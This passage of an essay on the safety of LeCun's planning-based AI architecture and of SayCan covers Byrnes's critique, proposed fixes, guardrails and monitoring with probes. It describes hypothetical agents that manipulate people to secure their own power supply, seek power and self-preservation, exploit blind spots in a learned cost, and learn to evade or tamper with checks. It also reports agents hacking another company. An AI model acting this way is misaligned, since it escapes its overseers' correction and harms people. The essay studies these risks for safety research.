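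One commenter replied that the world model is still a trained network, so it might be no easier to interpret than any other. The post's author answered that each action at least has a clear cause in this design, namely that the planner predicted a particular low-cost state. Decoding that state might be hard, but it would probably be much easier than working out a trained policy's aim from its internal activity.

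That comparison seems right, provided each part performs only its intended function. The post warns that if engineers train the whole system together, the world model or the configurator could learn policies of its own, and the predicted states would then no longer explain the actions. It also acknowledges that a powerful enough agent could learn to model the checks and avoid them. In the comments, its author calls the design "definitely dangerous by default" and would rely on adversarial simulations and a supervising process that turns the agent off when its plans look suspicious.

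In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) asks what goals the agent would have. Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like AI and shares many of LeCun's assumptions about what such AI will look like. His argument has two parts.

The first concerns the drives LeCun lists for the agent's own sake, such as hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent whose cost rises as its battery runs down will score plans by how reliably they keep it charged. If its world model predicts that people might not recharge it, plans that give it control over its own power supply will score better, including plans that manipulate those people. Deleting the three drives wouldn't solve this, since the agent may need curiosity to learn, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell also gives it reason to seek power and preserve itself.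 Treating the agent well wouldn't solve it either, because people respond to kindness partly out of other motives, such as friendship, which somebody would have to build into the agent.

The second part is about building them in. LeCun gives only a few phrases on social drives, so Byrnes fills in a procedure:

1. Record video from the robot's cameras.
2. Have people score each frame on questions such as whether nearby humans are feeling joy, whether someone is praising the robot, and whether anyone is in pain.
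3. Combine the scores into one number, with pain counting against the rest.
4. Train a network to predict that number from any frame.
5. Freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

An agent could get nearly perfect scores from this network by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin, so delirious that they thank it. Byrnes gives this as an illustration, not an exact prediction. He argues that the planner tends to find scenes that the network scores wrongly, because the network learned from ordinary scenes and the planner searches through every scene it could bring about. The critic has the same weakness, because it must estimate the cost of plans unlike anything in its experience.

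The heroin example needs an agent far more capable than today's robot planners, but the mechanism behind it can occur in less capable agents. It is the same mechanism as in the juice and chair examples, except that a trained network's blind spots are harder to list than a formula's.

A commenter objected that the cost in LeCun's design takes latent states as input rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might ease the first problem, but only if the labels are right, and people would be labelling vectors that nobody can interpret. He added that the latent variables presumably change as the world model learns, while the cost must stay fixed. If a cost term detects "liquid on the table" from one direction of the latent space and further training moves that information elsewhere, the term will measure something else. Engineers could freeze the encoder, as Assran and colleagues did for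 V-JEPA 2-AC, but then the robot's perception would stop improving.

Byrnes expects a solution exists, because people have brains and are sometimes kind, though he doesn't think this is a strong argument. He wants researchers to solve the problem before they build the rest of the system. Otherwise they might know how to build capable agents long before they know how to build agents that care about people.

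He and the 2022 post agree more than they seem to. Byrnes also thinks it useful that the world model and the critic are separate and that engineers know which is which. They differ mainly on whether inspection can make up for a badly chosen goal. Inspection might be enough while the planner is weak. But a planner with a bad cost function constantly produces bad plans, so the check has to catch nearly all of them, whereas with a good cost function the same check would rarely be needed.

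### A proposed repair

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes design changes in response to Byrnes. The first is an "Altruism Controller", a module that records how much of a plan's score normally comes from social terms and how much from terms such as energy or resources. The mix depends on the level of planning. The score for opening a cabinet to find a knife depends mostly on convenience, while the score for a whole day's plan should depend mostly on whether people end the day happy. If most of the score for a day's plan suddenly came from resources, the module would trigger new planning at a higher level or have the configurator reset the actor.

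This would catch an agent that neglects its social terms, but not the agent in the heroin example, whose plan scores very well because of those terms.

To address that case, a second change would give the critic extra networks, each trained to judge whether a plan meets the standards of a discipline such as ethics, epistemology or psychology. The author acknowledges that people disagree about these disciplines, that it isn't clear a network can learn them from examples, and that the work might need a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The author also accepts that the Altruism Controller could fail or that the agent could tamper with it, but says that no other practical approach is provably safe either.

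A commenter then removed the problem of disagreement by supposing that only one person's opinion counts, and still had no idea what code to write. The exchange leaves this unresolved, since the reply adds places where a judgement of human welfare could go but doesn't supply the judgement. In their next post, the reply's author proposed training the agent on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" based on a language model. Those judgements would then come from text, which would bring the source of goals in LeCun's design closer to SayCan's.

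### LeCun on guardrails in 2026

LeCun continues to present the architecture as the safeguard. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asks for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasts this with fine-tuning language models to make them safer. Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave in Davos in January, has the fullest recent version of his argument. He argues that nobody can guarantee a language model's behaviour, because its training covers only a tiny share of the possible prompts. His own systems would have specific objectives, and guardrails would constrain them at inference time, while they plan.

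One way to write this is

minimise cost(s₁, …, s_T) subject to g_j(s_t) ≤ 0 for every guardrail j and step t

where s₁, …, s_T are the predicted states. A planner that enforces these limits will never choose a plan that it predicts will break one. This is a real advantage over a system that only tends to behave well because of its training, and it holds for goals the designers never tested. But it is a guarantee about predictions. It says nothing about harms that no guardrail mentions, and g_j may itself be a trained network with the weakness that Byrnes describes. The argument about prompts then applies here too, since the training of g_j covers only a tiny share of the states that a planner could propose.

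In the autumn LeCun put more weight on ordinary engineering. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He called them "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He may be right about the sandboxes, but if an agent breaks into another company while doing what it was asked, its goal leaves out something important, and better sandboxes wouldn't have corrected the goal.

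According to 박, he said in Seoul on 12 October that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. The remark about fine-tuning is consistent with what he said in January if fine-tuning reduces dangerous answers without ruling them out. He has long compared AI with jets, but the comparison sets a higher standard than he suggests. Aircraft engineers can state what each part must do and test whether it does, which nobody can yet do for a cost term that stands for human welfare.

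### What SayCan inherits from its language model

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, raised the corresponding objection to SayCan in 2022, that a robot that takes its goals from a language model also inherits the model's misunderstandings. If a person says "put it in the dishwasher" and the model takes "it" to mean the cat, the robot may try to put the cat in the dishwasher, while a chatbot that made the same mistake would only produce a silly sentence.

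Marcus credits Google with including a feasibility check, but points out that a feasible action can still be harmful. A robot might be able to put the cat in the dishwasher, and the success estimates would then raise that action's score, because they measure only whether the robot can do it. He adds that engineers routinely use formal verification for microprocessors and large aircraft, but that there is no obvious way to apply it to a language model. There is no obvious way to apply it to a learned world model either, so the objection also applies to LeCun's comparison with jets.

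Part of Marcus's objection is weaker now. He expected little understanding from "superficial statistical mimics", but current models would rarely confuse a cat with a plate. The rest of the objection applies however good the model is. A request can be ambiguous to anyone, and a home robot carries out so many requests that even a low rate of misreadings would eventually matter, because some mistakes, such as Marcus's example of putting the cat in the dishwasher, are unacceptable even once.

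Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that language models can interpret instructions in ways that are unsafe in a particular situation. Their design limits the damage in two ways: the model can only choose from a fixed list of skills, none of which was trained for cats, and a person could read all 551 labels and delete any that seemed dangerous. That review doesn't cover harmful combinations, though. "Pick up the sponge" and "go to the stove" are each harmless, but the robot could then put the sponge down on a hot ring.

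Second, SayCan's plan is in words, and the scores show which alternatives came close. The words also affect what the robot does, because each label is an input to the policy that moves the arm. In a VLA, by contrast, the movement can differ from what the written reasoning describes. But SayCan picks only one skill at a time, so a supervisor can approve the next step without knowing what the robot will choose after it.

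Later systems lack most of the first protection. A planner that sends free text to a VLA can request anything, including actions nobody thought to forbid, so safety depends on the model's judgement of each request.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests this judgement. Sermanet and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on SayCan, introduced it in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They generated undesirable situations from images of real scenes and from hospital reports of injuries. They also generated written rules for robots, and a model using the best of these agreed with people's judgements 84.3% of the time. A benchmark like this concentrates on risky cases that a robot would seldom meet, so the remaining 15.7% isn't an accident rate.

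The best answer to Marcus's example is to ask a person when unsure, since "do you mean the plate?" takes a few seconds. The newer ASIMOV-Agentic also tests this. Both benchmarks mainly test what a model decides. A model that refuses to put the cat in the dishwasher could pass even if the VLA it directs would close a drawer on the cat's tail.

### Checking words and decoding predictions

A plan in words leaves out how the robot will carry it out. "Wipe the table" describes both a careful wipe and one that knocks a glass to the floor, so an overseer can't tell from the plan which will happen. A predicted latent state can distinguish the two, but it is a long list of numbers that is hard for a person to interpret.

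Someone can train a probe to read a world model's representation for the answer to a particular question, such as whether a glass is upright. The 2026 probing studies of V-JEPA models suggest that this can work but is fragile. Joseph and colleagues' probes did worse near the network's output, which a planner uses, and Punzo and colleagues' results depended heavily on the type of probe. A supervisor who found no sign of a falling glass wouldn't know whether the glass was safe or the probe was too simple.

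Even a good probe can let a dangerous action through when the planner searches widely. V-JEPA 2-AC compares about 8,000 candidate movements before each action. Suppose that 1% of them would tip the glass, and that a probe correctly classifies 95% of these dangerous movements and 95% of the safe ones. It would wrongly reject about 400 safe movements, but thousands would remain. It would also pass four of the 80 dangerous ones. If tipping the glass had no effect on the cost, the planner would pick one of those four about once in 1,900 choices. But if the shortest wipe goes straight through the glass, those four may well have the lowest costs of the movements that passed, in which case the planner would pick one nearly every time.

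If internal activity could be translated into sentences, overseers wouldn't need to think of every question in advance. Work on language models has made some progress on this. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team is moving away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translation into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

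A world model trained only on video is probably harder to translate into words, because its training never tied its latent states to language. The Grounded World Model is more promising because it predicts inside a network that already matches videos with text. A supervisor could in principle use that match to reject any movement whose predicted video fits "a glass falls on the floor". This check would work only if the description covered the harm and the network could detect a small glass at the edge of the picture.

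A decoder cannot recover information that the latent state leaves out. If the encoder omits the glass, even a plan that would break it will look safe. Overseers can also check only as far ahead as the plan extends, which in V-JEPA 2-AC is one or two movements.

Sometimes there will be no plan to decode. In a November talk, transcribed in Chinese as 网易's *LeCun：AI 研究者应放弃四条技术路线，别把重点放在 LLM 上* (2026), LeCun distinguishes deliberate planning from actions so familiar that they need no thought, such as getting up from a chair. In his 2022 design, a policy trained to copy the planner takes over familiar actions. This may be safe enough for a well-practised wipe, but the policy moves the arm without predicting anything. A supervisor who relied on reading the predictions would have to run the world model alongside the policy, or trust that the glass is where it was during practice.
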